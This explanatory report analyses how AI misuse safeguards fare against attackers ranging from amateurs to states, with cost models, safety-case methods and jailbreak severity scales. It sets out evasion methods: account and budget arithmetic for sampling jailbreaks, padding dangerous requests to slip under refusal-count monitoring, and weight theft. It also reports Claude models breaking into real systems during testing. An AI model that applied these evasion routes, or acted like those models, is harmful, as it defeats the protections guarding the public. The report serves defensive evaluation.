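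Classifiers have the best public evidence of any safeguard here because outsiders can test them. Results from FAR.AI and AISI suggest that a strong classifier can stop an individual who runs someone else's attack program, but not a team that can spend months building an attack that learns.

### What a ban adds

Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p = 0.001, and each failure brings a ban with chance d = 0.05. An attempt can end in success, in a ban, or in a plain refusal that leaves the attacker free to try again. Only a success or a ban ends the account's run, so the chance that the run ends in success is

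success per account = p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

which comes to about 2%. The average number of accounts the attacker uses is the inverse of this:

accounts needed = 1 + (1 − p) × d / p

or about 51. Luck makes a large difference. Half of all attackers would succeed within 35 accounts, and about one in 20 would need more than 150.

Bans leave the average number of attempts at 1,000 but force the attacker to spread them over many accounts, at about 20 each. The table shows the average number of accounts for other values.

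| Per-attempt chance of success | 1% chance of a ban per failure | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 6 | 21 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11 | 51 | 201 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 101 | 501 | 2,001 |

The number of accounts an attacker needs depends almost entirely on the ratio of the ban rate, d, to the chance that an attempt succeeds, p, so a better classifier also makes bans more effective. If a developer cuts p tenfold and raises d fourfold, the attacker needs about 40 times as many accounts.

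### Who can get that many accounts?

At an assumed $10 each, 51 accounts cost $510, and 1,000 attempts at ten cents each cost another $100. Hackers in RAND's lowest tier have up to $1,000, so even an amateur could afford the attack in this example, though the bans would add a lot of tedious work. With 501 accounts and 10,000 attempts, the total is about $6,000, which an individual professional could pay. With 2,001 accounts and the same number of attempts, it is about $21,000, which takes the resources of a criminal group.

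Identity checks raise the price of each account. If an identity that passes costs $200 (also an assumed figure), 51 accounts cost $10,200, slightly more than RAND's limit for an individual professional. The check would then move the attack up two tiers without changing the model or its classifier.

But attackers can also take over other people's accounts. The hacktivist's stolen API keys came from real customers, so checking those customers' passports at sign-up would not have helped. Organisations can also open accounts in huge numbers. At a 5% ban rate, the 3,500 fraudulent accounts that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba-affiliated operators would be enough, on average, to get one success on a request with a p of about one in 70,000.

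All these calculations assume that a company treats each account separately. But it can link accounts by looking for shared payment details, devices or network addresses, or for similar requests. Comparing requests works unusually well against a sampling attack, which consists of variations on one request that resemble each other even when they come from different accounts.

If the company can't link an attacker's accounts to each other, a patient attacker always succeeds eventually, and bans only determine how much that costs. Suppose instead that after each ban, the company has a 10% chance of linking all the attacker's accounts and shutting the attacker out for good. With p and d as before, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding falls to 17%, however much money they have. It is 67% if the chance of linking is 1%, and 4% if the chance of linking is 50%.

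A criminal organisation can reduce the chance that a company links its members' accounts by giving each member separate devices, payment cards and wording, and a state can do this more thoroughly. There is no public data on how often companies link such accounts. The Alibaba-affiliated operators sent millions of requests a day at their peak, so companies evidently don't link accounts immediately, at least when the requests look harmless.

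### Rate limits

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given time. On its own, it does little to stop anyone with many accounts. With a limit of 100 requests a day per account, 100,000 attempts would take almost three years from one account but ten days from 100 accounts.

A rate limit mainly helps by giving a slow detection system time to work. In the example above, the average account makes only 20 attempts before its ban, so a limit of 100 a day would make no difference. But if the ban comes from a human reviewer who takes a day to reach the case, an account that sends one request a second could make 86,400 attempts by then, compared with 100 under the limit. The limit would be a serious obstacle for an individual with three accounts but much less of one for a gang with hundreds, and a state has years to keep trying anyway.

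### The cost to everyone else

A company could lower p and raise d, but it would then block more legitimate requests. Dangerous requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. If 100 of 10 million daily requests are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will block 95 dangerous requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one in 100 blocked requests will be dangerous.

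In its explanation of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that the classifier blocks because they are close to dangerous ones. Anthropic deliberately made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for its other models, accepting more false alarms to be more certain of blocking dangerous requests.

This burden falls mostly on people whose legitimate work resembles what the safeguards block, such as virologists and security engineers. Someone who asks for recipes will rarely notice it. If a biologist sends 1,000 requests a year and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of them, that makes 10 blocked requests. With a 5% chance of a ban for each one, as in the attacker's case, the biologist has a 40% chance of losing the account within the year. Some will switch to a less protected model before that happens. The scientists' platform in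 Anthropic's threat report did so automatically whenever Claude refused.

### Looking for a search

Monitoring across requests can distinguish the biologist, who has ten refusals scattered through a year of normal work, from the attacker, who is refused nearly every time.

Suppose the company keeps the same classifier but counts refusals in each block of 20 requests and closes an account at the fifth refusal in a block. The attacker now gets about five attempts per account and needs about 200 accounts, up from 51. The biologist's chance of losing the account in a year falls from 40% to about one in 15,000.

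The biologist's real risk would be higher, because false alarms cluster. Someone who spends an afternoon on a paper about a dangerous virus might trigger five in a row. An automatic ban is therefore a poor response to a single mistaken block. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford describes a gentler approach, in which repeated blocked requests lead to a warning or reduced access before a ban.

Attackers can also evade the rule by mixing four dangerous requests with 16 harmless ones in each block of 20, so they never reach the fifth refusal. Making 1,000 attempts this way takes 5,000 requests, which cost at most $500 at ten cents each, and a single account is enough. To catch this, the company has to review a longer period and look at what the refused requests have in common. A thousand refusals on one subject would stand out in a month's history.

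This kind of review can use more powerful classifiers than live filtering, which has to screen requests quickly and with little compute. Anthropic said in 2025 that it ran such classifiers offline to identify jailbreaks and attempts to find them. However, the attacker may already have the answer by the time the review flags the conversation.

Monitoring also intrudes on customers' privacy, a concern Clifford raises too. To find a pattern across weeks, a company has to keep and analyse weeks of customers' conversations, most of which it has no good reason to see.

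There is little direct evidence that monitoring stops searches. AISI's automated attack triggered a great many flags, but it ran on accounts exempt from bans. The attack therefore showed that monitoring can detect such a search, but not how soon a company would act.

### When the jailbreak already works

Monitoring for a search relies on failed attempts, and an attacker who already has a working jailbreak makes far fewer of them. Suppose an attacker needs 20 answers, p is 0.8 with the jailbreak, and d is still 0.05. They can expect about five refusals in total and have a 78% chance of getting all 20 answers from a single account. An attacker who had to search for each answer separately, with a p of 0.001, would use about 1,000 accounts.

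The rule of five refusals in 20 requests would catch this person a little more than a third of the time. If they mixed in an equal number of harmless questions, it would catch them less than a tenth of the time. When the rule misses them, the company has to recognise the jailbreak or notice what the answers contain, and both are harder if the jailbreak works by making the conversation look innocent.

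An attacker may already have a jailbreak that they bought, copied from a forum, or developed on a private copy of an open-weight model. Monitoring therefore works best against individuals and groups who search for jailbreaks on the company's service. It works much less well against people who buy jailbreaks from them, until the company finds the jailbreak and patches it for everyone.

### Trusted access

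Some requests are dangerous or useful depending only on who sends them. A security engineer testing an employer's network and a criminal attacking it may type the same words, so a classifier that sees only those words cannot tell them apart. Trusted access deals with this by giving fuller capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose the company has checked. Anthropic, for example, offers Claude Mythos 5 by invitation and releases the same underlying model to the public under the name Fable 5, with stricter classifiers.

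Defenders can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have equally good tools, and researchers can study dangerous diseases without being blocked by the filter. Once people with a real need have another way to get access, the company can also make the public classifier stricter with less harm to legitimate users, since fewer of those it wrongly blocks will have no alternative.

However, every trusted user adds some risk. If each one has a 0.1% chance per year of misusing their access or having their account stolen, a programme with 100 users has about a 10% chance of an incident in a year. A programme with 10,000 users should expect ten incidents a year. Keeping the programme small reduces this risk but excludes many of the hospitals, small companies and universities that need help defending themselves.

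Insiders are the clearest weakness, because they may not need to pass any check. In April 2026 an outside tip alerted Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling companies who had exploited a flaw to get an API key. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they had access for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no biological classifier to block anything. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors took no weights or customer data.

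Anthropic's systems left a larger gap by marking some contractors' traffic as internal use for almost a year, which exempted it from the biological classifiers. About 50,000 people exchanged 133 million messages with its models this way. If one in 10,000 of those people had wanted to do harm, five would have had an unfiltered model without trying to jailbreak it. There is no sign that anyone used it for harm. But the blogger thezvi sensibly concludes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that if someone turns out to have beaten the classifiers, there is a good chance they went around them rather than using a jailbreak.

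Honest users can also cause trouble. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, Anthropic reviewed incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems while running without cyber safeguards for testing. In three of them, an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic now asks testers who receive models without these safeguards to commit to best practices.

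For a state, the trusted-access check is mainly paperwork. A government that can set up a fake research centre in Latin America to spread propaganda could also set up a laboratory or security firm and apply in its name, or recruit somebody who already has access. Trusted access probably works best against individuals and small groups, who can't easily fake an institution with a history.

### Removing the knowledge

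The safeguards described so far are meant to stop a model from revealing hazardous information it learned in training. A developer can instead keep such material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum groups this approach with unlearning, which is meant to remove specific knowledge after training.

If filtering the training data works, the model never learns a particular method, and an attacker who draws 10,000 answers from it gets only guesses. Success then levels off, however much the attacker spends. Filtering also still works if the weights are stolen, unlike bans, monitoring and classifiers that run outside the model.

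But *Position* (2026), a paper about how alignment methods could serve censors, points out that a model can still produce the filtered information if someone trains it further or supplies the material in the request. An expert who has the relevant papers can upload them and ask for help applying them. A novice usually doesn't know which papers to look for, so filtering hinders novices more than experts. The model may also work out some of the missing facts from the general science it learned.

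*Position* objects that a government could use the same technique to remove facts it dislikes, and that users would have trouble noticing. It also argues that only well-resourced actors can change the original data and retrain a model from scratch. This limits who can abuse the method, but it also makes a developer's filtering mistakes expensive to correct.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that recent research has produced strong safeguards by filtering training data, but that the experiments are costly and error-prone, and developers wait a long time to learn whether a change worked. Filtering is probably better suited to preventing biological attacks than cyberattacks. A developer can leave out papers on making a virus more dangerous and still have a model that most customers want, but the skills behind a cyberattack are largely the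 programming skills that customers pay for.

### Stealing the model

Safeguards that run on the company's servers can stop only attackers who use those servers. A state might prefer to steal the weights. RAND notes that a thief needs only the computers to run the model and a description of its architecture, which they may be able to infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running a leading model at under half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief can then use the model as freely as an open-weight one, and the company never sees the questions.

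Theft has drawbacks for a state too. It requires a serious operation that might fail or be discovered, and the stolen copy falls behind as the company develops better models. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, a state may decide to wait for them to catch up. Theft makes the most sense when the closed model can do something important that no open-weight model can.

RAND's five security levels correspond to its five levels of attacker.

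| Security level | Attackers it should stop | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | Basic measures on which RAND's experts largely agreed |
| SL2 | Individual professional hackers (OC2) | Further measures with similar agreement |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders (OC3) | Few people with access to the weights, hardened interfaces, a monitored supply chain |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups (OC4) | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers of security |
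| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for storage, eight independent layers, strict limits on suppliers |

The hardware limit slows theft by capping how much data can leave the system each day. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes. If the cap is ten gigabytes a day, copying one terabyte takes 100 days, which gives the security team that long to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

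The experts disagreed even more about the top two levels. One thought SL3 would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND itself concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were still well short of that. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) summarises the finding as the companies being insufficiently protected against sophisticated attacks by China and other states. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) gives a fuller account. Two people familiar with security reviews placed both companies at or just below level three.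 Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied their security, said on the record that neither was fully there.

Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a fair reason to doubt the exact level. But Anthropic's August risk report describes sophisticated insiders, and states using chains of new software weaknesses, as "out of scope" for its current protection. The report adds that no leading developer meets the standard of protecting against these attackers. Anthropic and RAND therefore seem to agree that a determined state could probably steal a model, and to disagree mostly about how well the companies are protected against everyone else.

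*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies have been hiring from US intelligence agencies. In its security roadmap, Anthropic describes prototypes in which key work is cut off from outside networks. It built them mainly to learn how much productivity it would lose, which is the main obstacle to isolating work this way. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports Rosen's view that better security means isolating systems, controlling suppliers more tightly and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow a company racing its rivals.

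Weight security also matters against the lower tiers, because a stolen model can spread. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. If a copy stolen by a state got out, an individual could use it with no bans, monitoring or identity checks. A company that protects its weights perfectly can still lose its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal the ideas behind a model, and an employee could give away some of those ideas in a short conversation.

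### Safeguards against tiers

The ratings below are judgements. "Strong" means most attackers in that tier would probably fail or give up, "some" means many would have to spend significant time or money to get around the safeguard, and "little" means most could get around it. An asterisk marks thin evidence. The ratings assume the attacker doesn't already have a working jailbreak. If they did, classifiers, rate limits, bans and monitoring would be less effective against every tier.

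| Safeguard | What the attacker pays | Individual | Small group | Criminal organisation | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training alone | Attempts | Some | Little | Little | Little |
| Strong classifiers | Attempts, expertise | Strong | Some | Some* | Little |
| Rate limits | Time | Some* | Some* | Little* | Little* |
| Bans with linked accounts | Accounts | Strong* | Some* | Some* | Little* |
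| Identity checks | Convincing identities | Some* | Some* | Little* | Little* |
| Monitoring across requests | Accounts, risk of exposure | Strong* | Some* | Some* | Little* |
| Trusted access | An institution or an insider | Strong* | Strong* | Some* | Little* |
| Filtered training data | Missing knowledge | Some* | Some* | Little* | Little* |
| Weight security at about level three | A successful break-in | Strong | Strong | Some* | Little |

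## How can attack costs inform a decision to release a model?

No safeguard in use stops every attacker, and curves of attack success against spending have no natural point at which a model becomes safe enough to release. If attackers succeed on 4% of requests with one budget and 24% with ten times as much, the curve doesn't show whether either rate is acceptable. The developer has to choose which attackers to stop and how much risk to accept from the rest.

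Other industries set numerical limits on the risk they accept. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once per billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). AI companies rarely commit to anything so specific. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, allows the company to deploy a model with High capability once the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

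### Measuring the effort

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents one for an imaginary developer whose model would be dangerous without safeguards. The developer has to show that releasing the safeguarded model adds less than a threshold, T, to the harm expected each year. T could be measured in deaths or dollars.

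The case covers only novices, meaning individuals with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues call each serious effort to cause large-scale harm an "attempt". Each one lasts more than two weeks and can include many requests to the model, so "campaign" is a clearer word here.

The developer starts by measuring how much work it takes to get past the safeguards. Specialists write a set of requests that a novice would need answered. A red team, people paid to defeat the safeguards, then tries to get the answers. They can reword requests, split them up and take them in any order. They can also use anything a novice could use, including jailbreaks bought on the black market. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Each tester's results are plotted as a curve of requests answered against time spent on evasion.

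Bans would interrupt this test constantly, so the developer leaves the testers' accounts open. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds a time penalty to their score. A separate team determines the size of the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

The contractors earn a bonus for making the estimated risk as high as possible, and they own no shares in the company, because a tester who profits from the release might not try hard to block it.

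### From effort to expected harm

The developer then puts the result into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which has seven inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Campaigns per year | Expert judgement |
| D | Damage per successful campaign | Expert judgement |
| f(t) | How the time people will spend varies between campaigns | Expert judgement |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no model | Expert judgement |
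| p_pre(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Useful requests per day with an unguarded model | Experts, using capability tests |
| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team |

Expected harm per year is the number of campaigns, times the damage from a success, times the average chance of success:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

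The developer calculates this once with no model and once with the safeguarded model. The difference is the harm that the release adds, and the developer compares it with T.

The safeguarded model needs its own success curve, p_post, and the red team's result supplies it:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Suppose a novice can use two answers a day, so using 60 answers from an unguarded model takes 30 days. If getting 60 requests past the safeguards adds another 60 days, the same progress takes 90 days. The novice could still cause harm, but many people will give up before they finish.

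The next table uses invented numbers to show how the calculation works. In this example, the safeguards triple the time a campaign takes.

| Time the person will spend | Share of campaigns | Success, no model | Success, unguarded model | Success, safeguarded model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 9 months | 5% | 1% | 10% | 2% |

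An attacker who spends nine months using the model with safeguards gets as much help as they would in three months without them, so their chance of success falls from 10% to 2%. Attackers who will spend only a month would get about ten days' worth of help, and would do better not to use the model.

With 20 campaigns a year and $1 billion of damage per success, expected harm is about $16 million a year with no model, $228 million with an unguarded model and $31 million with the safeguarded model. Releasing the safeguarded model therefore adds about $15 million a year, compared with $212 million for the unguarded one. If T were $50 million, the developer could release the safeguarded model.

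Two-thirds of the added harm comes from the 5% of people who will spend nine months. If their share were 15%, with fewer people giving up after a month, the release would add $35 million in harm. The result depends heavily on the size of this group, which is one of the hardest inputs to estimate.

### Where the safety case is weakest

The model adds the time a novice spends on jailbreaking to the time spent on the rest of the project, which assumes the novice can't do both at once. Sampling attacks undermine this assumption because a program can send requests while the novice sleeps or works in a laboratory. If the search takes none of the novice's working time, the safeguards in the example cause no delay, and the added harm goes back up to $212 million.

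Money would then be the main obstacle. At 1,000 attempts per answer and ten cents per attempt, the 180 answers that a novice could use in three months would cost $18,000, within the $30,000 limit. Account bans might still stop the search. A developer that uses this method should therefore measure the money and accounts that evasion requires, as well as the hours.

Clymer and colleagues also assume a fixed number of campaigns per year, so their estimate omits any extra campaigns that people may start because a model makes success more likely. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false and argue that a developer can compensate by choosing pessimistic values, but this works only if the developer knows roughly how pessimistic to be.

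A sound safety case limited to novices provides little evidence about the risk from trained biologists or states, so a developer needs separate estimates for each tier of actor it intends to stop.

Someone may publish a universal jailbreak after the model is released, so Clymer and colleagues propose that the red team keep searching for jailbreaks, and that the developer buy any that a novice could afford and update the model and its classifiers every 24 hours. If a forecast shows risk rising past the threshold T, the developer would have one month to fix the safeguards or restrict access.

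Clymer and colleagues chose a one-month response time arbitrarily, but they tested it in a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats every safeguard. With their example inputs, risk took three months to pass the threshold because novices still needed time to finish their campaigns, so a one-month response would have been fast enough. It would be far too slow for a cyberattack that needs only a few answers from the model and can be carried out in an afternoon. They leave such fast threats to future work.

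AISI, which co-wrote the paper, presents it as one way to connect test results to deployment decisions. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes the central problem as deciding which measurements to use and what thresholds to set for a given level of risk. The paper offers a method for the measurements but leaves the value of T to the developer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

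### Counting actors and attacks separately

The risk-modelling method that Murray and colleagues published in December 2025 addresses part of the problem with a fixed number of campaigns. It splits the total in two:

expected harm per year = number of actors × attacks per actor per year × chance that an attack succeeds × damage per success

AI can independently change the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, and how likely each attack is to succeed. Suppose 100 criminal groups each carry out two attacks a year. If AI saves enough work that each group carries out four, and the easier money attracts another 50 groups that do the same, the number of attacks rises from 200 to 600 a year. Expected harm triples even if no attack becomes more likely to succeed.

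Safeguards can reduce the risk of misuse in different ways. Identity checks may reduce the number of actors, rate limits and bans may reduce how often each actor can try an attack, and classifiers may reduce the chance that an attack succeeds. A single figure for "misuse attempts" would not show which of these a safeguard had changed.

The method begins with a scenario that consists of an attacker, a target and a type of attack. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues suggest using RAND's categories OC1 to OC5 for the attackers. Their lists of attackers, targets and attack types allow 560 combinations, so they model only a representative selection. They break each attack into steps and multiply the probabilities that each required step succeeds.

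Specialists first estimate every quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI, then estimate how it would change with increasingly capable models. They are typically asked how likely a criminal group would be to develop a certain kind of malware if a given coding task were the hardest one its AI model could reliably solve. For each answer, they give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies in between. A computer then draws thousands of combinations of values from these ranges to produce a range for the total.

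In one small but encouraging check, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. But a check with one reviewer can't show that the genuine estimates were right. The process is also slow, since a single risk model can take specialists up to a month of part-time work.

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, published by GovAI, applies a similar breakdown to worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves. It separates attackers' capability, their willingness to release a worm, and the resulting damage. If AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite exploits, worms that damage data would plausibly cause billions of dollars of extra harm a year. The willingness estimate is essential because many people who could release a worm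 don't want to.

Treating the number of actors separately doesn't explain what determines it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't link this number to the chance of success, although more people would probably try if success became more likely. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* makes the same objection and adds that the number of actors also affects the chance of success, because heavy losses lead defenders to improve their security. Both effects could be large for crime, where profit is the motive, but are probably smaller for terrorism, where few people want to carry out an attack, however cheap it is.

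### Which attackers do companies name?

Both methods need a description of the attacker. The table compares five of the policies in Zhang's survey, with Anthropic's entry updated to July 2026.

| Company and date of policy | Chemical and biological weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | People with "basic technical backgrounds"; a "well-resourced team" | None named |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Novice" actors; an expert; terrorists | "Unilateral actors"; "professional hackers" |
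| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Meta, April 2026 | From small cells with low or moderate skill to well-resourced groups with high skill | None named, but compares the model's work with that of expert teams |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Medium-skilled people with a science or engineering education; experts with doctorates | From a low-skilled actor to "a well-resourced and expert actor" |

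OpenAI's entry may soon be out of date. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was replacing its Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework's Critical threshold for cyber, which concerns what a model can do without a person guiding each step. The lower High threshold, quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also describes tasks without specifying an attacker. Defining thresholds this way makes sense for an AI agent that can do most of the work itself, but someone still has to start the agent and pay for it, and the thresholds don't specify how much that person can spend. A separate document from May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, has its own risk tiers and a procedure for deciding whether to accept a risk.

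Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more specific than the version that Zhang surveyed. Its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons now refers to a "well-resourced team" instead of "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". A footnote gives the example of a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent doctoral graduates of leading universities. That budget fits OC4 on RAND's scale.

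The same policy recommends that "well-resourced and -staffed threat actors" be unlikely to "reliably jailbreak" such a model, but it defines neither phrase. This too is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following it alone. For its own models, Anthropic promises to cover more kinds of request with protections at least as strong as those it designed to stop people with basic technical backgrounds. A safeguard that meets this promise could still fail against the team in the footnote.

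### A "novice" with no budget

Most of these labels describe education or skill. OpenAI's novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and Microsoft's expert has a doctorate. Neither description includes how much money the person has or how long they will keep trying, so testers can't use either one to decide how many attempts a test should allow.

A hypothetical safeguard follows the simple growth formula with a = 0.4 and b = 100,000, and each attempt costs ten cents. A novice with $1,000, RAND's limit for an amateur, could make 10,000 attempts and would succeed on 4% of requests. A novice with $30,000, the limit that Clymer and colleagues use, could make 300,000 attempts and would succeed on 43%. A developer could truthfully report either figure as the success rate for novices.

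"Well-resourced" is even less precise. It could describe a criminal group with $1 million or a state programme with $1 billion, and it covers both teams that pay for more attempts and teams that hire experts to invent a new attack.

Several companies say they want realistic tests. In the passages that Zhang quotes, Microsoft wants testers to consider the resources available to real attackers, Meta wants them to consider attackers' money and access to computing power, and OpenAI wants them to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. An outsider can't check whether a test meets any of these aims unless the company also states a budget. A budget, a time limit and a level of skill would roughly determine how many attempts the test should allow.

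### Rating a single jailbreak

A developer also has to decide what to do when someone reports a new jailbreak after release. For this purpose, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale along with its explanation of the safeguards on Claude Fable 5. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on the sum of scores on four axes:

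| Axis | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or kinds of attack it works on |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with AI it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique |

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Otherwise, assessors can raise the calculated level, for example when the company can't fix the weakness soon, but they can't lower it.

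The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious software weakness that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had made a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak today would be CJS-0, since every scanner detects the weakness. By the same logic, a jailbreak of a closed model becomes less severe once an open-weight model can do the same work.

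The draft defines ease of weaponization in terms of human effort, so a jailbreak that someone has to retry hundreds of times by hand would reasonably score lower than one that works immediately. But automation removes most of the work of typing requests and reading answers. If a jailbreak succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and each attempt costs ten cents, a program can find a success for about $100, and its owner may spend only a few minutes starting it. Under the draft's definition, automated retries should hardly reduce the score.

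Whether a computer can recognise a successful answer matters more. The draft lowers the score for capability gain when a jailbreak produces many bad answers and an expert has to pick out the good ones. That lower score is still deserved for tasks that need a person to judge each answer. But when a program can do the sorting, as in Heelan's exploit experiments, a low success rate mostly makes the attack more expensive.

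Retries can also get an attacker banned, even when they take no effort. It would therefore be more useful to rate a jailbreak by the money, human hours and accounts an attacker needs per working result while the developer's normal monitoring is on. Assessors who disagreed about whether a jailbreak was "easy" could then compare figures.

The scale covers one jailbreak at a time, so it can't replace an estimate of the overall risk. A model with fifty medium-severity jailbreaks may be more dangerous than one with a single high-severity jailbreak that the developer patches within a day.

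### Reporting success by budget

A more informative test report would give the success rate at several budgets, tie each budget to a named tier of attacker, and separate what the developer measured from what it extrapolated. Here is what it might look like for the invented safeguard above, if the developer made 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests:

| Attacker | Budget per request | Attempts | Estimated success | Plausible range | Basis |
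|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur (OC1) | $1,000 | 10,000 | 4% | 2–8% | Measured |
| Individual professional (OC2) | $10,000 | 100,000 | 24% | 2–57% | Extrapolated |
| Criminal group (OC3) | $1 million | 10 million | 84% | 2–100% | Extrapolated |

The range in the first row reflects chance in a test of 159 requests. The wider ranges allow for every way the curve could continue if attempts are independent. Success stays where it is if all the remaining requests are impossible, and rises most steeply if every request is equally hard. The middle estimates assume that the growth formula still holds.

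The developer should decide before the test which tier of attacker it wants to stop and what success rate it will accept. Suppose it had promised to keep the success rate for individual professionals below 10%. The estimate of 24% is too high, so it would have to improve the safeguard before release. The estimate's range also includes values below 10%, so it could make more attempts to find out whether the extrapolation was too pessimistic.

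Those extra attempts are expensive. At ten cents per attempt, making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests would cost up to $159,000, and making 100,000 at each would cost up to $1.6 million. The developer would pay less because it pays only its own computing costs, can skip requests that have already succeeded, and can stop work on each remaining request once an attempt succeeds.

The type of attack should change with the tier as well. A test that assumes a criminal group makes 10 million random attempts may badly underestimate the group if it can pay for an adaptive attack. Each row should use the best attack that the tier could realistically obtain and state the hours of expert work, the number of accounts, whether bans were active, and the cost of finding a universal jailbreak.

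### Is this false precision?

One objection is that these numbers look more scientific than they are. Nobody knows how many people will try to build a biological weapon next year. If a model multiplies four inputs, each of which could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in the worst case, or about nine if the errors are independent. A company could also adjust the inputs until the total fell below its threshold. Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

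Murray and colleagues reply that vague estimates are harder to correct than numerical ones. If a company predicts that a model will increase cybercrime losses tenfold and losses don't change, it knows it has to revise its estimates. A prediction that losses will increase "significantly" is much harder to disprove. Numbers also show which disagreements matter. In the invented safety case, a dispute over how many people would persist for nine months could change the decision, while a dispute over how many would quit after a month would change very little.

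A company that avoids numbers is still judging how much risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues point out that its choice of safeguards sets a tolerance even if it never states one, and that an unstated tolerance is hard for outsiders to examine.

The objection is much stronger against estimates of total harm than against success rates. A developer can measure how often an attack with a $1,000 budget succeeds, and another laboratory can repeat the test. Some comparisons are also more reliable than the totals they are based on. In the invented safety case, the safeguards remove 93% of the harm that an unguarded model would add, whether there are 20 or 2,000 campaigns a year and however much damage each success does. This percentage still depends on the success curves and on how long people persist, but not on the two inputs that are probably hardest to know. A company could reasonably base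 its release rule on success rates by tier, and use estimates of total harm, with their full ranges, to decide how strict the rule should be.

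## How have recent release decisions dealt with different attackers?

AI companies rarely publish numerical rules for releasing models, but each of their recent release decisions relied on assumptions about who might attack and what resources those attackers would have.

### An open model retrained by its developer

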